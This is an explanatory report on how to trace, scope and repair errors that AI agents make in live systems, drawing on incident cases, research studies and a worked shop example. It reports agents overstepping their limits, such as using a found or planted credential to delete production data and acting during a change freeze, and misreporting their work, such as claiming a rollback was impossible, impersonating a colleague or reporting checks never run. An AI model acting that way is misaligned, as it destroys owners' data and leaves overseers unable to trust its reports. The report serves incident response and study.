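# Isolating and remediating errors made by AI agents in production

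## What counts as an agent's error, and what repairing it involves

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out actions in other systems. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent told to clean up a test database will list the tables, delete some, look at the result and carry on until it judges the job done. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that companies now connect agents to customer databases, code repositories and financial software. Many of these are production systems, the live systems and data that an organization and its customers depend on. When an agent makes a mistake there, someone has to find where the mistake began, work out what it changed, stop the agent, and repair the damage without destroying the correct work around it.

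### How an agent changes a live system

The model only produces text. The software around it builds the context the model reads, runs its tool calls and keeps track of state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. To call a tool, the model writes a request that names the tool and its inputs. The harness sends the matching command to the outside system and adds the reply to the model's context, and the model chooses its next step. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) connected a test agent to nine database engines and gave it three tools: one ran a database statement, one listed what the database held, and one filed a report. If the model asked to delete a table, the harness passed the statement down an open connection, and the table was deleted unless a permission or a filter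 blocked it. No person checks a command before it runs unless the company adds that step.

The database checks the credential used to send the command, which is a password or token belonging to an account. A credential's permission scope is the set of actions it allows. The credential may belong to the user, to a service account that several programs share, or to an account created for the agent. People tend to grant broad permissions because it is convenient. When Kaya and colleagues followed each vendor's quickstart instructions, they ended up giving the agent a superuser account, which can do anything, in most engines.

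An agent can also find and use a credential that nobody meant it to have. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, hit a credential mismatch while working in staging, the company's test environment. It found a token with broad permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. Kaya and colleagues observed similar behavior in laboratory trials, where they restricted the agents' accounts and planted a superuser credential in an application table. The agents read and used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had rejected a request.

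### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech mixes up. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. An error stays latent until something detects it, and many errors never cause a failure, because nothing reads the wrong value or because a later write replaces it.

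Wang and colleagues describe a run that contains a fault, errors and a failure. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent, which was using the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. The fault was the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. The errors were the renamed account and the agent's false record that it had asked Alex. The failure was that the server never started.

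The origin of a failure is the first step at which something went wrong, and the symptom is the step at which the failure becomes visible. Someone who saw only the symptom of this run might shorten the agent's waiting time, which would fix nothing. Restarting the agent would clear the false record but leave the account renamed. In a study by Wang and colleagues, an AI model (Claude) judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. I wouldn't expect the exact proportion to hold in a live business, because a model made the judgments and the runs came from public research collections.

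An agent's error differs from an attack in that nobody intended harm. Avižienis and colleagues divide nonmalicious faults into mistakes, which are unintended actions, and bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out to be wrong. They mention operators who break a procedure to get past an unforeseen situation without realizing what damage may follow, which fairly describes the PocketOS agent. In an attack, by contrast, an outsider supplies the instruction, as when researchers crafted an email in 2025 to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sets that case beside accidental deletions. The repair may be the same for both, but the victim of an attack must also deal with an opponent who may still have access. Much of the guidance on agents is about such opponents. According to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I*,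 all seven failure modes that Microsoft added to its taxonomy in 2026 assume an attacker.

A software bug is a fault that developers put into a program before it went into use. It tends to recur under the same conditions, and correcting the code removes it. An agent's mistake comes from a choice the model makes during use, and the same prompt may produce a different choice next time. The two are easy to confuse because the harness is ordinary software and has bugs too. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had crashed the run, and the harness then put out a final answer that no agent had written.

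A wrong answer that nobody acts on leaves nothing to repair. If a person acts on it, harm may follow, but through a human decision. Kumar and colleagues code such cases separately and count 36 among their 487 records, compared with 380 in which the agent itself acted. A wrong answer that the agent saves to its memory, however, is a latent error, and later work may rely on it.

### The mistakes on record

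For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The reports came from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and forum threads about production failures. They sorted the reports with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed the result by hand, and kept 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera, which published the study, sells security products and advertises one of them, Agent Guardian, above the findings on the study's web page.

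| Kind of mistake | Cases | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data or code | 65 | The PocketOS database, gone in nine seconds |
| Missing or bypassed access limits | 59 | Asked to close one trading position, a coding agent moved about 1,446 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, between a user's accounts |
| Disrupting a service | 30 | An agent at Amazon Web Services deleted and recreated part of a production environment, which caused an outage of roughly 13 hours |
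| Silently corrupting data or code | 23 | Invented records that pass for real ones; reverts that undo people's work unnoticed |
| Exposing data or secrets | 22 | A coding agent displayed keys from a developer's private files |
| Losing money | 19 | A runaway loop made 2.3 million calls to an outside service in one weekend |

These counts add up to 218, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Perhaps they counted some cases under two headings. Some of their examples also fit poorly. Robotaxis that froze in traffic are very different from a language model with database access, and Sears exposed customer records through a publicly accessible database, which can happen to a company that has never used AI. Three cases list the same $47,000 bill, so I suspect one story was counted more than once. Accounts of the PocketOS case also conflict. Halamish and Tokarev write that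 some recent data was permanently lost, while Kaya and colleagues write that the hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups.

The collection is good evidence that these kinds of mistake happen, but poor evidence of how often. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer also sells agent-security products, found that 92 of their 487 records involved no adversary, and that a real party suffered harm in 87 of those 92. They warn that such counts are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The true number of mistakes is surely higher than either count, because a company that quietly reverses an agent's change has little reason to publish it, and may not notice silent corruption at all.

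### Why backups suit an outage better

Companies already know how to recover lost data. They copy it at intervals, store the copies safely and, if they are careful, practice restoring them. One target, the recovery time objective, limits how long restoring may take. The *RTO* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the time a system's components can spend in recovery before the organization's mission suffers. A second target, the recovery point objective, limits how much recent work the company may lose. NIST's *RPO* entry defines it as the point in time to which data must be recovered "after an outage". For example, a shop with a recovery time objective of four hours and a recovery point objective of one hour must be selling again within four hours and may lose at most the orders from the hour before the outage, so it must copy its data at least every hour.

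Restoring a recent backup works well after an outage. Everyone can see roughly when the trouble began, the data from just before it is good, and little new work piles up while the system is down. Suppose instead that on Monday morning a shop's agent starts writing a wrong delivery address into one order in fifty, and the first customer complains on Thursday. The shop has stayed open, and every hourly backup since Monday morning contains wrong addresses. Restoring the last clean backup would remove those errors, but it would also erase three days of orders, payments and returns. The shop could meet its recovery time objective and still miss its recovery point objective by about three days.

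Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, describes the same problem with ordinary bugs. Among 19 data recovery efforts at Google, the hardest involved low-grade corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released. Replication, the constant copying of data to other machines, does not protect against this because it copies the corrupt row too, probably before anyone has found the problem. Restoring data from far back is also much more complicated, because it usually requires merging old data with current data.

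Wang and colleagues describe how agents make this old problem worse. When a conventional program retries a payment, it sends the identical request, so the receiving system can recognize the duplicate and ignore it. An agent writes the request again from scratch, and the new version may not match the first. Integrity checks can confirm that an item in an agent's memory is intact, but the item may still be false. Agents also act on services that their owners do not control and that a local backup cannot restore.

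### The five tasks

Repairing an agent's mistake involves tracing its origin, scoping the damage, stopping the agent, correcting what it changed and checking the result. Tracing uses the trace, the ordered record of what the agent received, what it decided, which tools it called and what they returned. Scoping means identifying the affected set, which is every record, message, decision or memory that the error changed, directly or through later work that relied on it. In the shop, this set includes the wrong addresses, the parcels already on their way to them, and any refund a clerk issued because a parcel never arrived.

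Stopping means ending the agent's loop and withdrawing the credentials it acts through (revocation). To repair the damage, the shop can return a system to an earlier saved state (rollback) or offset an action it cannot erase with a new one, such as refunding a charge (compensation). Some effects are hard to repair either way. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" feature for agents' changes, told IT Brew in *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

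Checking means confirming in the affected systems themselves, rather than relying on the agent's report, that the wrong changes are gone and the right ones are still there. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, during a freeze on changes. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback worked. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, the agent left no usable account of what it had done in at least 20% of the trials in which it caused damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting. The models tested were small, and larger ones may report better.

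In practice people usually stop the agent before they do anything else, although logically the tracing comes first. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about automated incident response, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. While the agent runs, the affected set grows as people try to measure it. Stopping the agent can cause problems too, such as leaving a data move half done. It may also come too late to limit the damage, as it would have at PocketOS. Even then, it is worth stopping the agent before the repair, because otherwise it may overwrite the repair as well.

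Precision remediation means stopping the responsible agent and repairing the affected set while disturbing as little else as possible. The shop would correct the wrong addresses, redirect the parcels and leave everyone else's orders alone. Veeam, which sells backup software, calls the restoration step "precision recovery". THE Journal's *Survey* (2026) describes this as restoring only what is affected instead of rolling back entire environments. In Veeam's survey, 40% of leaders were very confident that they could "isolate and precisely reverse" an agentic AI failure.

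"Isolate" can mean two things here. Isolating an error means finding its origin and separating what it affected from what it did not. Isolating an agent means running it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from the internet and from live systems. A company can be good at isolating agents and very bad at isolating errors. "Scope" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to an agent's permissions or to the damage from an error. An agent's permission scope limits what it could have changed, but a superuser's limits almost nothing, so scoping the damage has to start from what the agent did.

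## Tracing an error to its origin

An investigator usually starts from the symptom somebody noticed and works backwards through the run. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2026) gives a small example. At step 5, an agent decides not to check a configuration and assumes that a parameter is 40. It uses 40 in a calculation at step 12 and gives the user a wrong result at step 20. The user replies that the configuration specifies 42. The error began at step 5, but the user saw it only at step 20. Correcting only the final answer would leave the 40 in the agent's context, where the next calculation could use it again.

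### Why the failure shows late

A language model reads its own earlier text at every step, and that text often doesn't show which parts the agent looked up and which it guessed. Once the 40 is in the text, step 12 is sensible. Checking steps one at a time can therefore mislead, because many steps between an error's origin and its symptom are correct given what came before them.

Sometimes the information was right and a later step misused it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a web-browsing agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12, and a second agent used it at step 16 to compare two rankings. The system answered at step 19 that the rankings shared five films, but the correct number was six. The table was correct, so fixing the web search would not have prevented the error. The second agent had overlooked *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and counted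 the film below it instead.

Hand-offs between agents make an error harder to trace because the receiving agent gets a conclusion or an instruction without the material behind it. In 10 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different one, so the team could work carefully and still answer the wrong question.

An error may also pass from an agent to a person. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the company said that only one involved AI tools, and that in this incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The error could have originated in the wiki page, the agent's inference or the engineer's decision to trust the advice. Amazon, however,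 called the cause unrelated to AI and said its systems had let a user error have too broad an impact.

Researchers don't agree on which step to call the cause. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, consider whether the system could still recover. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch inventions lets it through, they blame the verifier. That is reasonable for someone redesigning the system, but the invention matters more to someone repairing damage, because everything built on it is suspect, including work done before the verifier ran.

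### Where errors began in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in full. For each run, Claude recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the failure and had to link it to a specific step or line. Eighty-eight of the runs come from Who&When, a public collection of failures on question-answering tasks.

In the Who&When runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap from origin to symptom was 67% of the run's length. In a 50-step run with these values, the mistake would occur at step 9 and become visible around step 42. Many of the runs were short, so the median gap was only 5.5 steps, but the longest gap was 126. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the origins were bad decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a result for a lookup that never took place, and 11% were observations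 that an agent misread or dropped.

In 68 runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure appeared. Agents ignored this evidence in 60 of those runs (88%). In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

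An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). The usual response was a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error, so the error recurred in a different form. Restoring the agent's own state from a checkpoint would have been enough in only 35 runs. This was mainly because the fault in 56 runs lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated it.

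Some of these results follow partly from the choice of runs, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failures. If an agent had noticed the contradiction and corrected its belief, the run would probably have succeeded and so been left out of the sample. The finding that no response removed the wrong state therefore doesn't mean that agents never correct themselves.

Wang and colleagues also have no figures for how closely human annotators would agree with Claude's judgments. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. People had already marked a "decisive" step in each Who&When run, which allows a partial outside check. The origin Claude chose matched that step in 40 of 88 runs, and came earlier in 37 and later in 11. Some earlier answers are expected, because a decisive step may only carry out a mistake already in the plan.

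The study's larger limitation here is that it used benchmark tasks in sandboxes. No run changed a shared or third-party system, so the study does not measure how errors spread through a company's live data. Based on its findings, it is still sensible for investigators to read the start of a run closely, even when the trouble appeared at the end, and to look for observations that the agent received and ignored.

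### What a trace has to record

Chen and colleagues measured how much harder it is to find an error's origin when the trace is incomplete. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in three agent systems. They recorded which component acted at each step and everything it received and produced. For tool calls, they also recorded the tool's name, inputs, outputs and status. For each run, they kept the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. They captured the traffic with a small program between the agents and the model, so they didn't have to change the agents.

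They then gave the traces to an investigating agent, both in full and with parts removed. With the full trace, it named the correct step about 30% of the time. Removing the agents' inputs lowered this to 19%, and removing the information about the whole run as well lowered it to 17%. Inputs matter because different errors can produce the same output. If an agent writes that a customer has no open orders, it may have misread the right record or correctly read the wrong one. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 Who&When failures, a developer with only the outputs could not reliably identify the cause.

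For investigators, a production trace needs to include details that a research trace can omit: the credential used for each command and what it allowed, any approval and who gave it, the model version, and the identifiers of the records that changed, which connect the trace to data lineage.

The harness's own events belong in the trace too. In 25 Who&When runs, the orchestrator's call crashed and the harness supplied the final answer. Wang and colleagues found that the human labels blamed a different agent in 21 of those runs.

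An agent's account of its own reasons cannot replace any of this. If someone asks an agent why it deleted a table, the model writes a new answer from the text in its context. The answer may be right, but the model can't look up the computation behind its earlier choice. The fabrications in the study by Wang and colleagues include checks that an agent reported but never performed. If an agent reports that it checked the backup, a complete trace with no call to the backup system shows that it didn't.

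Indirect evidence also suggests that a model's written answer can omit information the model has. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models transcripts of failed runs and asked which step was at fault. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to find the same step. On short transcripts, the written answers of one model, Qwen 7B, were right at most 14% of the time, while a probe on its activations was right 48% of the time. The comparison favors the probes because they were trained on labeled examples. The models were also explaining other agents' mistakes, so the result only suggests that a model might omit information when explaining its own.

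### What replaying a run can establish

Running an agent again may not reproduce its mistake. A model's output is usually partly random, and by the time anyone investigates, the database has changed and the provider may have updated the model.

People use "replay" for two procedures. An investigator can feed the recorded model outputs and tool results back through the harness, which may expose a bug in the harness but can't explain why the model made a choice, because the model doesn't run again. The investigator can also change one thing at a chosen step, rerun the agent from there, and see whether the failure goes away. In the earlier example, the investigator would replace the 40 with 42 at step 5. The rerun has to happen in a copy of the system, because otherwise the agent's commands would take effect a second time.

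A few clean re-runs may not show that a correction worked. Suppose that an agent, given a certain context, deletes the wrong table in 15% of runs. An engineer corrects the context and runs the agent five times without a deletion. Even with the old context, five clean runs in a row would happen 44% of the time (0.85 to the fifth power), so the engineer has learned almost nothing. Twenty clean runs in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so they would be decent evidence that the correction helped. They would show that the old context can cause the deletion, but to attribute the original deletion to it, the engineer would also need a trace showing that the agent had that context in the original run.

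The measured benefit of re-running is small so far. Chen and colleagues let an investigating agent re-run the failed system from the steps it suspected, to test what would have happened if those steps had gone differently. Its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and at identifying the responsible component from 65.9% to 66.7%. Jiang and colleagues don't re-run the system. Instead, a model proposes repairs to the recorded run and judges whether each would have prevented the user's complaint. This is safer than running the agent again, but it relies on the model's judgment instead of an experiment.

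### How well software finds the origin

Long traces take people a lot of time to read, so researchers have tried to automate the search for errors, a task they call automated failure attribution. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the standard test, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 126 mostly short runs by automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 longer runs by a hand-built system. People labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Zhang's team tried giving a model the whole trace at once, having it go through the trace step by step, and having it repeatedly halve the trace to narrow down the error.

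Deng and colleagues reran those methods with 2026 models and compared them with their own program, DeFA. DeFA first maps which earlier steps each step drew on. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each one got its information and how later steps used it, and looks for the correction that would have made the run succeed. On the full benchmark, it identified the agent responsible for the error in 72.3% of runs and the step responsible in 52.7%, which are among the highest published scores.

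| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 runs | Whole trace at once, GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When, short runs | Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 66.7% | 50.8% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, long runs | Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 82.1% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
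| TraceElephant, 220 failures | Investigating agent with full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, 300 runs with inserted errors | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% | Deng and colleagues |

The agent scores are higher than the step scores because there are only a few agents to choose from, and each may act many times. Only the step scores are useful to a company that runs a single agent. Those scores fall on long runs, which are probably closer to production work. The long-run scores in the study by Zheng and colleagues are all multiples of 1/28, so they probably come from only 28 runs.

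The score of 80% needs more caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. Every failure therefore has a known cause, which is an advantage over human labels. But an inserted error may look different from one that an agent makes on its own, and the test data can reveal the answer. For *BLADE* (2026), researchers removed metadata that showed where the errors had been inserted.

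*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. They trained a simple program to rank steps by their wording, and it picked the exact step in 90.9% of the Who&When Pro runs. On natural failures from TraceElephant, after training on that benchmark, it picked the exact step in 27.1% of runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Some of the gap may come from the amount of training data, which was 6,257 runs for Who&When Pro and 218 for TraceElephant. However, the program still scored 86.8% on Who&When Pro with the content words masked, which suggests it recognizes the style of an inserted error more than the substance. On agent frameworks absent from its training, it found the step in 49.0% of runs, no better than always choosing the last step (49.4%).

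Such programs may be more useful for shortlisting steps that may be faulty. On another set of natural failures, the top three choices in *RecordRoute* included the faulty step 78% of the time. Three random picks would have included it 35% of the time, though, because the runs averaged about nine steps.

We shouldn't expect any program to score 100% on natural failures, because people disagree about them. When experts first labeled the TraceElephant runs independently, their agreement on the step was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Many of these tests also give the investigating agent the correct answer to the failed task, which makes them easier than production work, where often nobody has the answer yet. When Chen and colleagues withheld the answer, the step score dropped from 30.3% to 26.1%.

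When the origin of an error is in doubt, it is safer to start the search for damage early. If the software identifies a step after the true origin, the search may miss changes the agent made in between, whereas starting too early means people check some records that were fine.

### The Kiro interruption

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage described earlier is hard to trace to its origin because the company disputes that its agent was to blame. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that an AWS system had been down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire, the sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

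Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or through manual action. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. A Reuters report carried by The Standard places the region in mainland China and quotes a spokesperson who called the event brief.

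Amazon also disputed the claim of a second outage, calling it "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

Both sides accept that there was an interruption in December, and Amazon accepts that an engineer's role had excessive permissions. The claim about the deletion rests on anonymous sources, and Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Neither account included a log. The Decoder mentions an internal postmortem, but The Stack notes that AWS publishes a full one only about once a year. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that clears the product.

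The two explanations are compatible. Broad permissions explain why a deletion could succeed, but not why anyone or anything attempted one. An engineer with the same role might have made a smaller change, and the same decision by Kiro might have produced only an error message if the role had been as narrow as its owner intended. Amazon's evidence supports the claim that access control failed, but not the further claim that AI played no part.

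A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before every action. The Financial Times quoted a senior AWS employee who said engineers had let the agent work without intervention. Both statements could be true if someone had switched the requests off or approved them without reading them. Several records could show whether either happened.

| Record | What it might contain | Where that would place the cause |
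|---|---|---|
| Approval log | An engineer saw the deletion and approved it | A human decision |
| Kiro's settings | Someone had switched off approval requests | The configuration |
| Kiro's full input | An instruction to rebuild, or a description of the environment as disposable | The instruction or the context |
| Kiro's full input | Nothing that made deletion look acceptable | The agent's choice |
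| History of the role | Permissions wider than its owner intended | Access control, as the reason the deletion succeeded |

Amazon could also give Kiro the same input in a copy of the environment, perhaps twenty times, and count the deletions. If Kiro deleted the copy nearly every time, its choice in December was not due to chance, and the same input would be dangerous under any role that allowed deletion. Repeating the runs with the narrower role would test Amazon's explanation. The deletion command would probably fail, but an agent may then look for another way to get access, as some did in the database trials by Kaya and colleagues.

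An automated attribution program would be unreliable here even with a perfect trace of the run. If Amazon is right about the role, the error began with a permission setting that someone made before the agent started, which isn't a step in the run. The program would have to choose among the agent's own steps, so it would attribute the error to the agent regardless of the actual cause.

Accounts people write afterwards can also change. An internal Amazon document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the March retail incidents. According to the Financial Times, which Roytburg cites, someone deleted that reference before Amazon's meeting about the incidents. Investigators should therefore give more weight to system records from the run and copy them before anyone restores or rebuilds the environment.

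## Working out what the error affected

Once investigators know roughly where an error began, they need to list everything it damaged. This would be straightforward if every system logged what each program and person read and wrote, but few companies keep such logs. Agents also make this harder because they read far more than they use.

### Following the reads

Start with the wrong writes, which are the changes the agent made by mistake. Add every later write that read a value from one of them. Then add the writes that read from those, and repeat until a pass adds nothing new. In symbols, if A₀ is the set of wrong writes, each pass computes

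Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ {later writes that read a value written by a member of Aₖ}

and the affected set is the first Aₖ for which Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ. The search always ends, because the log contains a finite number of writes. A deletion counts as a write, and any query that would have returned the deleted row counts as having read it.

Suppose a shop's agent enters costs from suppliers' invoices. A nightly job sets each product's price at 1.5 times its cost, and during the day a clerk sends quotes to customers. On Monday the agent reads "20.00" on an invoice for kettles, assumes the amount is in dollars when the supplier meant pounds, converts it, and enters £15.

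| Write | Author | What the author read | What the author wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Kettle invoice | Kettle cost: £15 (should be £20) |
| 2 | Agent | Another supplier's toaster invoice | Toaster cost: £24 |
| 3 | Scheduled job | Write 1 | Kettle price: £22.50 (should be £30) |
| 4 | Scheduled job | Write 2 | Toaster price: £36 |
| 5 | Clerk | Write 3 | Quote to a hotel: 40 kettles for £900 (should be £1,200) |
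| 6 | Clerk | Email from the hotel | The hotel's new phone number |

If each write points to the writes that read it, the graph has three separate pieces: 1 → 3 → 5, 2 → 4, and 6 by itself. The search starts with write 1. The first pass adds write 3, the second adds write 5, and the third adds nothing, so the affected set is writes 1, 3 and 5. The toaster's cost and price and the hotel's phone number can stay as they are.

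A write in the affected set needs checking, but it may be correct. For instance, if the job had a rule never to price a kettle below £30, write 3 would have been correct anyway.

The rule also can't find a write that should have happened and didn't. Perhaps a cost of £20 would have made the job warn the buyer about a price rise, but the log has no entry for a warning that was never sent. To find such gaps, someone has to rerun the job on a copy of the data with the right cost and compare the results.

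Database researchers worked on this problem long before agents existed. The simplest method in *Cooperative Update Exchange in the Youtopia System* (2009) for cancelling a bad update is to cancel every later update too, which is safe but wasteful. The system can instead track which earlier updates influenced each query's answer, though more precise tracking takes more computation. A less demanding method assumes that an update depends on any earlier one that wrote to a table it read. In the shop, this method would treat the toaster's price as dependent on the kettle's cost because both products' costs are in the same table.

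Checking which columns and rows each transaction touched narrows the search for affected transactions. In one test of *Ultraverse* (2022), a system for replaying a database's history with changes, researchers had to remove 102 bad transactions. The system did not replay three other types of transaction because they never touched the affected column. Among transactions of the same type as the bad ones, it replayed only those that concerned the same employees.

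### What the logs leave out

Databases log writes so that they can recover from a crash, but most don't log reads by default. For a scheduled job, an engineer can usually work out the reads from the code. An agent's trace should contain whatever its tools returned, and *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording what actually entered the model's context instead of everything the agent could have queried. Reads are harder to identify when an agent runs a script, because the trace may hold the command and its output but not the list of files the script opened.

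Reads by people are even harder to trace. A web log might show that the clerk opened the kettle's page on Tuesday morning, but not that they copied the price into a quote. The Amazon engineer read an agent's advice, drawn from an outdated wiki, and acted on it, but a database log would contain only the action. The practical remedy is to list everyone who opened the record while it was wrong and ask them what they did with it.

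The hotel may have entered £900 in its own budget and turned down another supplier. The shop can't see that and can only record what it sent, to whom and when. Each copy that left the company therefore needs its own entry in the affected set, and someone has to contact the recipient.

Several agents may also change the same record. Suppose a second agent loads the whole kettle record, fixes a typo in the description and saves the record. The database now lists the second agent as the last author of the £15 cost, so a search for the first agent's latest changes would miss it. Or the second agent might notice the mistake on Tuesday afternoon and enter £20. The cost now looks correct, but the price and the quote are still wrong. Investigators need the record's full history, including which version each reader saw.

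### Shared accounts

Investigators need to know which writes the agent made before they can trace what read them. This is difficult if several programs share an account. In a survey for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 43% of organizations said their agents used shared service accounts, and 31% let agents act under a person's identity. Only 36% gave an agent a dedicated identity, and 12% weren't sure what their agents used, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* The figures overlap because many organizations use several of these arrangements.

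The survey's best-known figure is that 68% of organizations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) gives the same figure for organizations that cannot "very clearly" distinguish them. If the survey used that wording, the 68% may include organizations that can tell the two apart fairly well. Aembit, which commissioned the survey, sells access management for software and agents, so it benefits if the problem looks worse.

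Black Hat MEA's *AI agent incidents* reports that 26% of the 300 respondents to a survey by Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, were very confident they could prove whether an AI agent had caused a security or fraud incident.

If the shop's agent and its pricing job both log in as "shop-service", the database log shows the same account for the first four writes. An investigator can match the commands in the agent's trace to the database log by their time and wording. This works if the trace is complete and the clocks are in sync, but it may fail if two agents send similar commands at about the same time. The investigator then has to consider every write the account made during that period. Giving each agent its own account avoids most of this work, and storing a run identifier with every write also distinguishes one run from the next.

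When an agent works under a clerk's name, the clerk's own correct changes also have to be treated as possible agent errors. The clerk may remember making some of them, but probably not who made each of several hundred small edits.

### What lineage and provenance records add

Data lineage is a record of where a piece of data came from and which later data was derived from it. Provenance usually adds who or what produced the data, when, and on what evidence. The two terms overlap heavily, and people use them loosely. Lineage software can often work out from the code of a company's scheduled jobs that the price column depends on the cost column. That covers the arrow from write 1 to write 3, but not the arrow from write 3 to the clerk's quote.

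*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) uses "change provenance" to mean a record of which decisions and tasks depend on a fact that has since been replaced. If the shop had stored the version of the price used for each quote, correcting the price would immediately give a list of quotes to check, and nobody would have to reconstruct the reads afterwards.

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that works in a folder on a scientist's own computer. The application automatically logs the agent's actions, and the agent has no tool for writing to the log. For every tool call, the application records the inputs, the time, the run, the model and the files that the agent read or wrote. It also stores a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the contents do.

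The application labels each link between a step and a file. If a tool names the file it opens, the link is "observed". If the agent runs a script, the application compares the folder before and after the run. Up to ten chats can work in the same folder at once, so when a neighboring step might have made the change, the application lowers the label to "inferred". A link based only on the model's statement stays "declared". An investigator could treat the observed links as settled and spend the time checking the rest.

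The log can miss some file links. The application compares at most 20,000 files, doesn't fingerprint files over 512 MB, and keeps at most 200 file links per step, though it marks any step where it hits a limit. Comparing the folder also can't reveal files that a script read but didn't change. Brueckner and colleagues tested the quality of the assistant's research but didn't measure how many links its log misses.

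Other software tries to recover missing links from the text. *LMLineage* (2026) describes a system that estimates which source each sentence of an agent's answer came from, and assigns some probability to the model's own knowledge. On 71 sentences from Chinese web research, searching for matching runs of words was faster and more accurate overall than comparing every line, which made so many comparisons that some lines matched by chance. The test was small, but it suggests that a more exhaustive search can make the affected set less accurate.

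### What the agent read and what it used

Even a complete log of reads doesn't show which reads affected a given write. The pricing job multiplies the cost it reads, so its output depends on that cost. But an agent's context can hold everything it has read during a run, including its own earlier steps, and the agent may not use all of it for each write. When the shop's agent entered the toaster's cost, the kettle's £15 was still in its context. If investigators assume that everything the agent had read influenced what it wrote, they have to count write 2 as affected, and therefore write 4 as well. If the agent had gone on to process 300 more invoices that morning, all of those would be suspect too.

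Marking only the work proven to depend on the error keeps the list short, but it can miss real damage. The agent might have carried its assumption about dollars over to the next invoice without writing it down.

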